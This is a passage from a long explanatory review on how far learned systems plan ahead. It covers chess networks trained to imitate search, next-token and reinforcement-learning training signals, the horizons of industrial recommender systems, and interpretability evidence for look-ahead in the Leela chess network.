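where π(a) is a move's share of the visits and p(a) is the probability from the network. The loss is lowest when the two match. After enough training, the network favors Y immediately, before any search. Its estimate of the result learns from who eventually won the game.

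*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes the general scheme, called Expert Iteration, in which a network (the "apprentice") learns to copy a search (the "expert"). The improved network then guides the next search, which gives the network something better to copy. Progress in each round depends on how much better the search plays than the network and how closely the network can copy it. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that a search by itself learns nothing that carries over to other positions, whereas a network can generalize. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the scheme works only if the estimates inside the search are accurate enough. If they are badly off, the search spends its visits on the wrong move and the network copies the mistake.

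AlphaZero's network replaced a great deal of search, though not all of it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 chess games against the program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero uses the same kind of training and normally searches too, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) notes that its policy network plays strongly without any external search.

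### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search a network can learn to replace, using the chess engine Stockfish as the teacher. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single machine about 24 years to compute. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimate from the board and the move. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction.

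The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including that people, unlike programs, resign lost positions, and that programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also ran a tournament between programs and tested each one on 10,000 chess puzzles.

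| Program | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, the teacher | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The network had not memorized the puzzles, since only about 1 percent of their starting positions appeared in its training data. But the compression was incomplete. The network's rating stayed about 400 points below its teacher's, and adding search raised AlphaZero's rating by nearly 700 points and Leela's by more than 500.

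When several moves won by force, the network rated them all near 100 percent and chose among them almost at random. It could begin one forced checkmate, switch to another on the next move, and occasionally fail to win, which a program with a plan would avoid. This happened because Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every forced mate in the training data as 100 percent, whether it took two moves or ten. To fix this, they consulted Stockfish when the top five moves all scored above 99 percent, so the games on Lichess involved some search.

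Strong play of this kind doesn't show how the network evaluates positions. It may have learned a vast number of patterns that go with good and bad positions, as a player of Nim can learn the rule about binary columns. Or its layers may work through a few moves and replies one after another, which would be look-ahead even though no search program runs outside the network. Training compared only the network's final number with Stockfish's, so it would reward both methods equally. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can hold an approximation of Stockfish's search algorithm, but their results establish this only for the algorithm's answers, not for its steps.

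One experiment varied the number of layers in a game-playing network while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 55 percent with two layers, 80 percent with eight and 81 percent with 16, and did not improve further with 32. More layers would help a network that follows a line of play step by step, but they also help a network recognize complicated patterns.

Describing a network's moves as planning does not show that the network looked ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports on networks built to play well rather than to copy a search. Its example of "long-term planning" is a network finding a famous maneuver by the grandmaster Nigel Short, who walked his king up the board. The maneuver takes several moves, but a network can play it by rating the king's next step highly each time.

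### What next-token training rewards

Basic language model training looks myopic. The model reads existing text and, at every position, assigns probabilities to the next token. The loss at that position depends only on the probability the model gave the actual next token, and it is low when that probability is high.

But the positions are connected. At each one, a transformer computes internal activity that serves its own prediction, and later positions can read this activity through a mechanism called attention. If the prediction at a later position is poor, training can therefore adjust the computation at an earlier one. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, separate the two influences on the computation at position i:

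∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σ ∇ᵢℓⱼ (sum over all later positions j)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the token right after position i, and ∇ᵢ is the direction in which training adjusts the computation at position i. In a story that contains the sentence "Anna put the key in the drawer", a record of where the key is doesn't help predict the period, but it will help a page later when Anna needs the key. The second term rewards the model for keeping that record.

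The training text already exists, so the model's predictions do not affect what comes next. This training can therefore reward the model for storing information that later predictions need, but not for writing something now because of where it will lead.

Information about later tokens in a model's activity may not come from training on those tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it is likely to help later, even though it does not help with the present token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, whatever helps most with the present token also happens to be useful later, so the model computes it without any incentive to prepare for later tokens.

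To tell them apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss on later tokens could not adjust activity at earlier tokens. A myopic model can still use its earlier activity, but training does not reward it for preparing that activity for later use. If it performs nearly as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain most of the ordinary model's performance.

The first experiment used an artificial task that calls for pre-caching. The model received a series of random numbers. With probability p, the correct output was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it was the current number. A model can pre-cache by computing sin(10x) for each number as it arrives, then adding up the stored results when it needs them. If it stores nothing, it has to compute ten sines at once, which is hard for a two-layer network.

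The ordinary models learned to store the sines. Their loss, adjusted for p, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models' loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26. Probes, which are small classifiers or formulas fitted to a network's internal activity, could recover sin(10x) from the ordinary models after the first layer, even at p = 0.01, where a stored sine has about a 90 percent chance of never being used.

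The result was different on ordinary text. GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Reading earlier text therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and all but 0.12 of that improvement remained under myopic training. Wu and colleagues also estimated that preparing for later positions raised the ordinary model's loss at each position by only 0.02. Breadcrumbs seem to explain most of what GPT-2 does.

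The gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the larger models apparently did more pre-caching. However, these models had already had ordinary training before the myopic training began, and every passage was only 64 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about preparation over longer stretches.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap with tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. The myopic models represented grammar about as well as the others, so pre-caching seems to matter for something more complex. Some of the difference from GPT-2 may come from the method. Attention applies trained weights to earlier activity before a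 later position reads it. Wu and colleagues let later losses adjust those weights, but Rofin and colleagues blocked that as well.

Rofin and colleagues also identified circuit sharing, which can produce information that looks like preparation. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if training teaches it to compute a feature where the feature is useful, it may compute that feature elsewhere too. In a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, they examined squares that had no bearing on the next move. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to how the network represented those squares, while direct training on the next move had no detectable effect.

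Researchers tested whether the features in Google's model Gemma 2 that most influence later tokens, relative to the next one, are also the best for predicting those later tokens. These features were worse at every distance up to five tokens ahead. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for this kind of prediction, in which the features a model computes to predict the next token also happen to be useful for predicting later ones. Being able to predict a coming word from a model's activity therefore doesn't show that the model prepared for it.

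Preparing for later tokens can compete with predicting the next one. Monea and colleagues built transformers with up to 1.7 billion parameters that use separate activity for the two jobs. At the largest size, this lowered the loss from 2.458 to 2.390, while a control with the same extra computation but no separation reached 2.410. Most of the improvement at that size therefore didn't require separating the jobs, though separation lowered the loss by about another 0.02 at every size they tried.

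How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task it learns. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on an artificial grammar with models trained to find paths. Before the first output token, the grammar models' activity carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while the path-finding models' activity also carried a good deal about later ones.

### Rewarding the final answer

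Reinforcement learning removes the limit that comes from training on existing text. The model writes its own answer, a checker scores the result, and training makes the tokens of successful answers more likely. Training can therefore reinforce an early token because of what it led to hundreds of tokens later.

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score:

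(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer scores +1.73 and the others −0.58. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets that answer's score, whether or not it contributed to the result. Training therefore rewards later outcomes but not any particular way of reaching them, so a model that compares future branches gets the same credit for an answer as one that recognizes a familiar pattern.

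### What small models learned from tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied what this kind of training changes inside a model. They chose tic-tac-toe because it has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can find the best moves in all of them by exhaustive search. They used GRPO to train three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to write some reasoning and name a best move. They rewarded the models for choosing a legal move, using the right format and agreeing with the search. As with the chess networks, the search had already covered the rest of the game, and the model only had to reproduce its result.

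| Model | Best move, before training | Best move, after training | Legal move, after training on legality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 8.0% | 75.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.4% | 42.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8.0% | 27.3% | 36.4% |

Only the largest model learned to play reasonably well. In positions with at least five legal moves, it was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for choosing a legal move at random. The other two models did worse than random, at about 33 percent each.

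The largest model did about as well on positions it had never seen (77 percent) as on those from training (79 percent), so it had not simply memorized positions. But it had not learned the general structure of the game either. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board does not change the strategy, yet the model chose corresponding moves on only 57 percent of pairs of equivalent boards. Its accuracy also fell from 76 to 50 percent when the board was drawn with text characters instead of described in words.

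In complete games, it forfeited 121 of 160 before training, mostly because it could not follow the rules or the answer format. After training, it forfeited none of 154, and 77 percent of its moves were optimal. It drew all 16 games against one of the weaker commercial models. Stronger ones beat it 84 times, and it must have made at least one mistake in each of those games, since perfect play always draws.

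Nagar and Tan then used probes to see what information the model held just before it began its answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 1.0 for whose turn it was and for the stage of the game, both before and after training. For the strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a threat that the player must block, they scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after, even though accuracy on the task had risen about ninefold.

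The prominence of some information did change. In the middle layers, information about whose turn it was became much less prominent, while information about the stage of the game became more prominent. A simpler measure confirmed the decline for turns but showed no rise for the stage of the game. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model improved by relying more on information already in the prompt, rather than by developing new strategic concepts.

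To find where the model chooses its move, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input. They made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. When they copied activity from one board to the other at layer 25 of 28, at the point where the model gives its answer, the model switched to the best move for the board the activity came from in 66 cases. It made that move in 10 cases without patching. When the activity came from an unrelated board, the model made that board's move in 12 cases. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

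This test locates the finished decision near the output but doesn't show how the model reached it. That close to the output, the copied activity may contain little more than the move. The middle layers could still do important work at other positions in the text, which the test didn't change.

Nagar and Tan offer two reasons why strategic concepts did not develop. First, the reward depends only on the move, so training does not favor search where simple cues already identify the right move. Second, a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which may favor picking out cues over searching. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not vary either factor.

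The negative result is also narrower than the conclusion. The probes tested for concepts the researchers had chosen in advance, and a model might evaluate moves in some other way. They covered 11 of the 28 layers and were applied only before the model had written any reasoning, so they would have missed a calculation that took shape during the writing. The written reasoning did sometimes contain look-ahead. In one case, the model worked out its opponent's forced reply and chose an optimal move, though it misdescribed the pieces on the board.

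The study's other major limit is the small size of its models, which have 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two of the three barely learned the task, and Nagar and Tan make no claim about the largest models or other training methods. The commercial models that won those 84 games may work quite differently, and the study did not examine them internally.

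## Finding how far ahead a recommender is trained to look

An outsider can often work out a recommender's horizon from its published design, without probing the network as Nagar and Tan did. Engineers have to specify what the model learns to predict and which rewards count, and their papers usually report both. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. What does the model predict? It could be a click, an answer to a survey, or the total reward over many steps.
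2. Over what period does the design add up rewards?
3. What is the discount factor?
4. Where does an episode end? Nothing that happens afterwards affects training.
5. What does the system compute when it serves an item? It might calculate one score per item, or simulate what could follow each one.

The answers to questions 1 to 4 give the horizon of the training objective. The answer to question 5 shows whether the system looks ahead when it chooses. What counts as one step also needs checking, because a step could be a ten-second video or a weekly visit to a streamer.

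### From the catalogue to the screen

A large platform has too many items to run its best model on all of them for every request, so it works in stages. Retrieval quickly narrows the catalogue to a list of candidates. A larger model then scores each candidate, and the system ranks them by score.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-tower model, a widely used retrieval method. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each item into a list of numbers. Items whose numbers best match the user's become candidates. The system can compute the items' numbers in advance, which makes the search fast.

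In Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a lightweight model selects about 10 to 100 short videos before other models predict how relevant and valuable the user will find each one. X starts with posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts retrieved from the rest of the network. A transformer then predicts the probability of several kinds of engagement with each post, and the final score is a weighted combination of these probabilities. (X published the code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).)

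In an invented example, such a score gives a watch a weight of 1, a like 10 and hiding the item −20.

| Video | Watch | Like | Hide | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% | 1% | 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.60 |
| B | 50% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.86 |

The system ranks B first, even though the user is more likely to watch A. Each prediction concerns only the user's reaction to the video being scored, so the model's horizon is one step. Later outcomes can still affect the ranking through the weights, if engineers choose those weights by testing which ones bring users back.

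The stages can also have different horizons. A ranking model trained on whole sessions can rank only the candidates it receives, and a retrieval model trained on clicks may already have left out the item that would have done better over the whole session.

### What one-step prediction misses

According to *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), recommenders in the industry commonly predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item, then show the item with the highest chance. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. The paper studies churn, meaning users leaving, for a recommender that knows the tastes of the population but not those of the person using it.

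There are two equally common types of user and two categories of content, called "niche" and "safe" here. Each user stays until they get a recommendation they dislike. The recommender's goal is to collect as many likes as possible.

| Category | Type 1 likes it | Type 2 likes it | Chance of a like now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Safe | 79% | 81% | 80% |

A myopic recommender picks the safe category. Both types of user like safe content about equally often, so a like raises the probability that the user is type 2 only from 50 to 50.6 percent. The recommender therefore keeps picking the safe category for the whole session.

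To find the value of this policy, suppose a user likes each recommendation with probability p. The chance of at least one like is p, of at least two p², and so on, so the expected number of likes is

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

With safe content, this is 0.79 / 0.21 = 3.76 for type 1 and 0.81 / 0.19 = 4.26 for type 2, an average of 4.01. The optimal policy, always recommending niche content, gives 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 for type 1 and 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 for type 2, an average of 9.56 likes, more than twice as many.

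The myopic policy does worse because the expected number of likes, p / (1 − p), rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising a type 1 user's chance of a like from 79 to 95 percent makes that number five times as large, but the myopic policy compares only the chances of a like on the first item, 80 percent for safe content and 52.5 percent for niche. It also ignores what the recommender would learn. After one like for niche content, the user is type 1 with probability 90 percent, and the next niche item has an 87 percent chance of a like, against 79 percent for a safe one. Even a myopic recommender would choose niche content from then on, but it never makes the first niche recommendation. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases of this kind the optimal policy can beat the myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor.

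The recommender must count likes from at least the first nine recommendations to prefer niche. Over eight, safe wins by 3.33 to 3.25; over nine, niche wins by 3.57 to 3.47. Discounting later likes can also make safe win. If the discount factor γ applies from the second like onwards, each type's value becomes p / (1 − γp), and niche wins only when γ is above about 0.85. At γ = 0.75, safe wins by 2.00 to 1.71.

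Keinan and Ben-Porat also give an algorithm that searches for the best sequence of categories in larger cases. The best policy is a fixed list, because a dislike ends the session and the recommender never has to respond to one. The system could therefore do all its searching before a user arrives and then read from the list.

### Keeping one step but changing the target

Real platforms do not have such a tidy model of their users, and the outcomes they care about arrive slowly. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) gives the example of a video service that can measure clicks immediately, the number of returning users weekly, and subscription renewals monthly. The slower measures are closer to what the company wants, but they provide far less data, and it is harder to tell which recommendation was responsible for the result. Many companies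 therefore keep a one-step model and train it to predict a proxy for later satisfaction.

Spotify's podcast recommender, which Zhang and colleagues describe, has an unusually clear target:

score = P(discovery | shown) × E[active days in the next 60 | discovery]

A discovery is the first time a user listens to a podcast, and an active day is any day they listen to it. Suppose one podcast has a 10 percent chance of discovery and would then get 3 active days on average, while another has a 4 percent chance and would get 12. Multiplying the chance by the active days gives scores of 0.30 and 0.48. A system that predicted only discoveries would show the first podcast, but Spotify's would show the second.

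This score has a 60-day horizon, much longer than a session, with no discounting. It counts only listening to that podcast and leaves out the recommendation's effect on the rest of the user's listening. At serving time, the system multiplies two predictions for each candidate without simulating anything.

A new podcast, however, has no 60-day record. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that updates its estimates as each day's listening comes in, and tested it on hundreds of millions of users over two months. Compared with waiting the full 60 days, it raised active days per recommendation shown by 7 percent overall and by more than 50 percent for recently released shows. Discoveries per recommendation fell slightly overall. Both groups in the test used the 60-day score, so these gains come from learning faster, not from looking further ahead.

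Pinterest, where users save images and videos called Pins, predicts what happens later in the same visit. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first looked for behavior that comes before a lasting return. Of the users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4 percent were active on at least three days in each of the following two. Saving Pins and following a chain of related Pins were both linked to a higher chance of returning this way. Light browsing across many topics was too, but after Wang and colleagues adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen, it was linked to a lower chance.

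They turned these findings into rewards for the ranking model to predict. One adds up saves, downloads and screenshots during the rest of the session, discounting later ones. Another penalizes Pins that users open and abandon almost immediately. A third is for engaging with content outside a user's established interests, and these examples get double weight in training. The model learns from recorded behavior, without reinforcement learning, and the weighted score includes the predicted rewards alongside the immediate reactions.

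Wang and colleagues tested the rewards on 1.5 percent of Pinterest's home feed traffic for three to four weeks. The first reward, based on downloads and screenshots, raised "successful sessions" by 0.36 percent and weekly active users by 0.1 percent. A session counts as successful if it includes at least one action such as searching, saving a Pin or opening one. Both effects are small but statistically significant. The evidence that deeper sessions cause people to return is weaker because it comes from observing users, and people who already like Pinterest probably both stay longer and return sooner.

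Companies can also ask users what they think of a recommendation. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how people would answer the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" In a test with over 10 million users, adding its prediction to the ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent. The question is about the video the person has just seen, so the survey answer is a better target but has the same one-step horizon.

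A different survey question extends the horizon to future visits. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, predicted next-day return better than engagement signals or other survey questions did. In this design the user looks ahead, and the model learns to predict the user's forecast.

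### RecoMind: learning from simulated sessions

A proxy scores a recommendation by what happened after it, when the old recommender was choosing the later items. With reinforcement learning, the score can instead reflect what would happen if the later items were well chosen too. In the churn example, the first niche item is a good choice only if more niche items follow it.

Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest built for video. Trying out random recommendations on real users would annoy them, so the researchers used an existing one-step model as a simulator. They had trained that model on 700 million sessions to predict whether a user would save a video, watch it, watch it for at least ten seconds, hide it or leave. A simulated session runs as follows:

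1. The simulator starts from a real user's recorded interests and recent history.
2. The learning system picks a video.
3. The one-step model predicts the user's reactions. The simulator records a reaction as having happened if its probability is above a threshold, such as 50 percent, and adds it to the history.
4. The system receives the predicted probability of a save as its reward.
5. The session continues with another video, unless the model predicts that the user leaves.

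A second network learns action values from many such sessions by temporal-difference learning. It begins as a copy of the one-step model, set to output the probability of a save, so it starts with sensible short-term rankings and gradually learns to include later rewards. During training it usually picks the video with the highest value. One time in five it explores, but only among the top quarter of candidates, because random picks from 100 million videos would nearly always be bad.

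When a real user arrives, the retrieval stage supplies candidates, the network computes one value for each, and the system shows the video with the highest value. Suppose video A has a 10 percent chance of a save and leads to a situation worth 0.20, while B has a 7 percent chance and leads to one worth 0.36. With RecoMind's discount factor of 0.75, the values are

A: 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.25

B: 0.07 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.34

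A one-step system would show A, and RecoMind would show B. But RecoMind's network outputs 0.25 and 0.34 directly, as cached values, without calculating the 0.20 or the 0.36. The simulator is no longer running, and there is no tree of possible outcomes. If the user hides the video, the history changes and the network outputs different values, but it is responding to something that has already happened.

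RecoMind predicts total discounted saves within a session. Its discount factor corresponds to a horizon of about four videos, which is longer than one step but still short. A save ten videos later counts for less than 6 percent of an immediate one. The same discount factor was too low to find the better policy in the churn example. An episode ends when the user leaves, so the reward doesn't depend on whether they return tomorrow. At serving time, the system computes one number per candidate.

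Ben Ayed and colleagues tested RecoMind on 40 million users against a system that ranked videos by the predicted probability of an immediate save.

| Measure | Change in simulation | Change in live test |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |
| Videos hidden | −2.5% | not reported |

The comparison is useful because both systems are designed to increase saves and differ mainly in whether later saves count. The largest gain was in longer watches, which the reward did not include. A plausible explanation is that users have to stay to save another video, so the system learned to keep them watching. However, the baseline was fairly weak. Platforms normally combine several predictions, and a one-step ranker that also weighted watching might have narrowed the gap.

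### Other horizons, and one recommender that does look ahead

Knowing that a system was trained with reinforcement learning is not enough to tell how far ahead it was trained to look. Matveev and colleagues point out that two recent recommenders trained this way, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with an existing ranking model rather than to maximize long-term reward.

Their own system works at the retrieval stage and learns from five billion recorded interactions with a music service. They train it with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method. The reward for each track is 1 for a like, plus up to 0.1 for the fraction of the track the user played. An episode is an unbroken run of recommended tracks, and the discount factor is 0.9.

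The recorded tracks came from an older recommender, so tracks it chose often would have too much influence over training and tracks it chose rarely would have too little. Matveev and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by the new system's probability of choosing the track divided by the old system's. They also multiply by the corresponding ratio for each of up to nine following tracks, because the later rewards depended on those choices too. Long products of ratios can become extreme, so they cap the result at 0.5.

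The new system's estimated reward per session was 0.631, compared with 0.605 for a model trained to predict the next track and 0.618 for one trained only on tracks that users liked or finished. These estimates combine recorded sessions with a model of users' reactions. No real user has received the system's recommendations, so the result is much weaker evidence than a live test.

Matveev and colleagues also tried adding actual look-ahead search at serving time. The system generates several possible sequences of eight tracks, a feedback model predicts the user's reaction to each track, and the system recommends the first track of the best sequence. With enough sequences, the model trained on liked and finished tracks did slightly better than the one trained for long-term reward. A system trained on a myopic objective can therefore gain a longer horizon at serving time. But the researchers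 used the same feedback model to choose the sequences and grade the results, so the experiment cannot show that real listeners would benefit.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has tried a much longer horizon. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) treat all the interactions between one user and one video creator as a single long episode. Separate networks estimate the pair's future clicks, views, follows and gifts (virtual items that viewers buy for live streamers). The system considers fewer than 300 candidates. For each one, it picks the adjustment with the highest learned value and uses it to scale the ordinary ranking score.

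Each step is one interaction between the pair, and the next may come weeks later. A discount factor of 0.9 worked best in a simulator and gives a horizon of about ten interactions, however long they take. The long delays also made training difficult, because the company's logs contained both of two successive interactions only 47 percent of the time. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the missing next state. They used it only to fill in missing training data, so even a system with a learned model of what comes next may not use it to look ahead.

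Li and colleagues ran two live tests, each on 20 percent of users. On the live-streaming feed of Kwai, Kuaishou's overseas app, revenue rose 38.6 percent between July and October 2024 (95 percent confidence interval 13.4 to 60.3 percent), and the number of people sending gifts each week rose 5.4 percent. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, where the system aimed at watch time, average watch time rose only 0.131 percent and weekly retention 0.021 percent. Li and colleagues consider the retention gain highly significant for a company of Kuaishou's size, but the two tests together give no reason to expect a large effect every time a recommender gets a longer horizon.

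### What engagement leaves out about welfare

Ben Ayed and colleagues describe RecoMind's gains as improvements in user satisfaction, but they measured watching and saving. People may watch more because the videos are better or because stopping has become harder, and these measures don't distinguish between the two. Rastogi and colleagues note that optimizing for engagement can fill a feed with clickbait or toxic content. Meta found that its earlier rules for inferring users' interests had a precision of 48.3 percent, so more than half of the matches they identified were wrong according to the surveys. The new model raised precision to 63.2 percent, so more than a third of its matches were still wrong.

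A longer horizon does not solve the problem if the reward is still engagement, because people return to things they regret as well as things they enjoy. Kwai's extra revenue came from its users, and the test did not measure whether they were glad to have spent the money. A recommender may also change what its users want, which makes their later choices weaker evidence that it served them well.

Averages can also hide losses. Pinterest first penalized any Pin that a user closed within one second without taking further action. Overall home feed figures improved, but engagement and retention among less active users began to fall. Wang and colleagues found the problem only because they had kept measuring for longer and looked at the groups separately. They fixed it by lowering the limit to half a second for less active users.

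In the churn example, the optimal policy more than doubles the expected number of likes, which Keinan and Ben-Porat call "social welfare". All of the gain goes to type 1 users, whose likes rise from 3.76 to 19. Likes from type 2 users fall from 4.26 to 0.11, and nine out of ten of these users leave after the first recommendation, so a satisfaction survey attached to the second would miss them. In that survey, 87 percent of the remaining users would report liking what they saw, compared with 80 percent under the myopic policy. To learn how the type 2 users fared, the company would have to contact people who had already left.

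## Looking for future moves inside game-playing networks

Strong play alone doesn't show whether a network looked ahead, so researchers examine its internal activity as it chooses a move, looking for signs of later moves. Games suit this work because their rules are exact and the best sequence of moves is often known.

### Three tests, and how each can mislead

Suppose a network plays the A/B problem from the first section, with visible payments that change from round to round, and usually chooses well. An investigator wants to know whether the network works out the second choice before making the first.

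Investigators usually start with probing. They record the network's activity before the first choice in thousands of rounds, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the network's second action from that activity. An accurate probe shows that the activity contains this information in a readable form. But the payments are in the input, so the activity also carries traces of them, and the probe may have learned to predict the second action by comparing the payments itself. To check, investigators can train the same probe on the raw input, or on the activity of a network with random weights, and see how much worse it does. Even a probe that passes this check doesn't show that the network uses the information.

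Activation patching tests whether the network uses information about a later payment when it chooses. The investigator runs the network once with the usual payments and once with the 9 changed to a 0, then copies one piece of activity from the second run into the first. If the network switches from B to A, that piece carried information about the later payment that affected the choice. But if the piece comes from near the output, it may hold only the finished decision, as it probably did in Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe model. The two inputs also have to be nearly the same, or other differences between them could cause the switch.

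Ablation removes a component of a network, usually by setting its activity to zero. If the network then chooses worse moves, it relied on that component for something, though not necessarily for look-ahead. The network may also do worse simply because it never trained with parts missing, so careful investigators also remove comparable components as a control.

If blocking a component has little effect, the component may still matter, because other components may carry the same information. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a position where a queen can give checkmate because a bishop protects the square it lands on. They blocked the route by which three components passed on the bishop's influence, and the probability of the mating move fell only from 28.8 to 23.4 percent. When they subtracted twice the components'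 normal contribution, it fell to 0.7 percent. They concluded that the network spreads similar information over several layers, but such a strong intervention may also do general damage.

### The third move in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues applied all three tests to Leela's network with the engine's usual search switched off. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test one square at a time.

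"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation. It excludes puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough for those, and puzzles that the full network got wrong, because its activity might not contain the right continuation. This leaves about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate. The paper counts each side's turn as a move, so the knight move is the first, the pawn's capture is the second, and the checkmate is the third.

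The patching test required a second board that differed from each puzzle in one important detail. The researchers tried many small changes, such as removing a piece, and kept those that strongly affected the full network's output but hardly affected the smaller one's. Then they copied activity from the changed board, one square and one layer at a time.

The changed square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the last layers. In between, the square where the third move lands became unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55.

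The network moves information between squares through 360 attention heads. Each head has 4,096 entries, one for every ordered pair of squares, which set how much information one square receives from the other. One head in layer 12 often moved information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the entry for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

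Other heads follow the movements of one type of piece. When the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from reading the square where the rook would land. Such interventions lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles, while doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network computes what the piece would do after landing.

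Finally, a probe identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights. Together, the three tests make a strong case that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles, since each covers a weakness of the others. But the puzzles aren't typical positions. In 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent before the selection, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent replies elsewhere. The study therefore doesn't establish how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

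### Further moves, and a second line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice of move in most types of puzzle, though the effect ranged from strong to barely visible. The head in layer 12 seemed to carry information back from that square as well. This head mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while a neighboring head was more active when the line ended otherwise.

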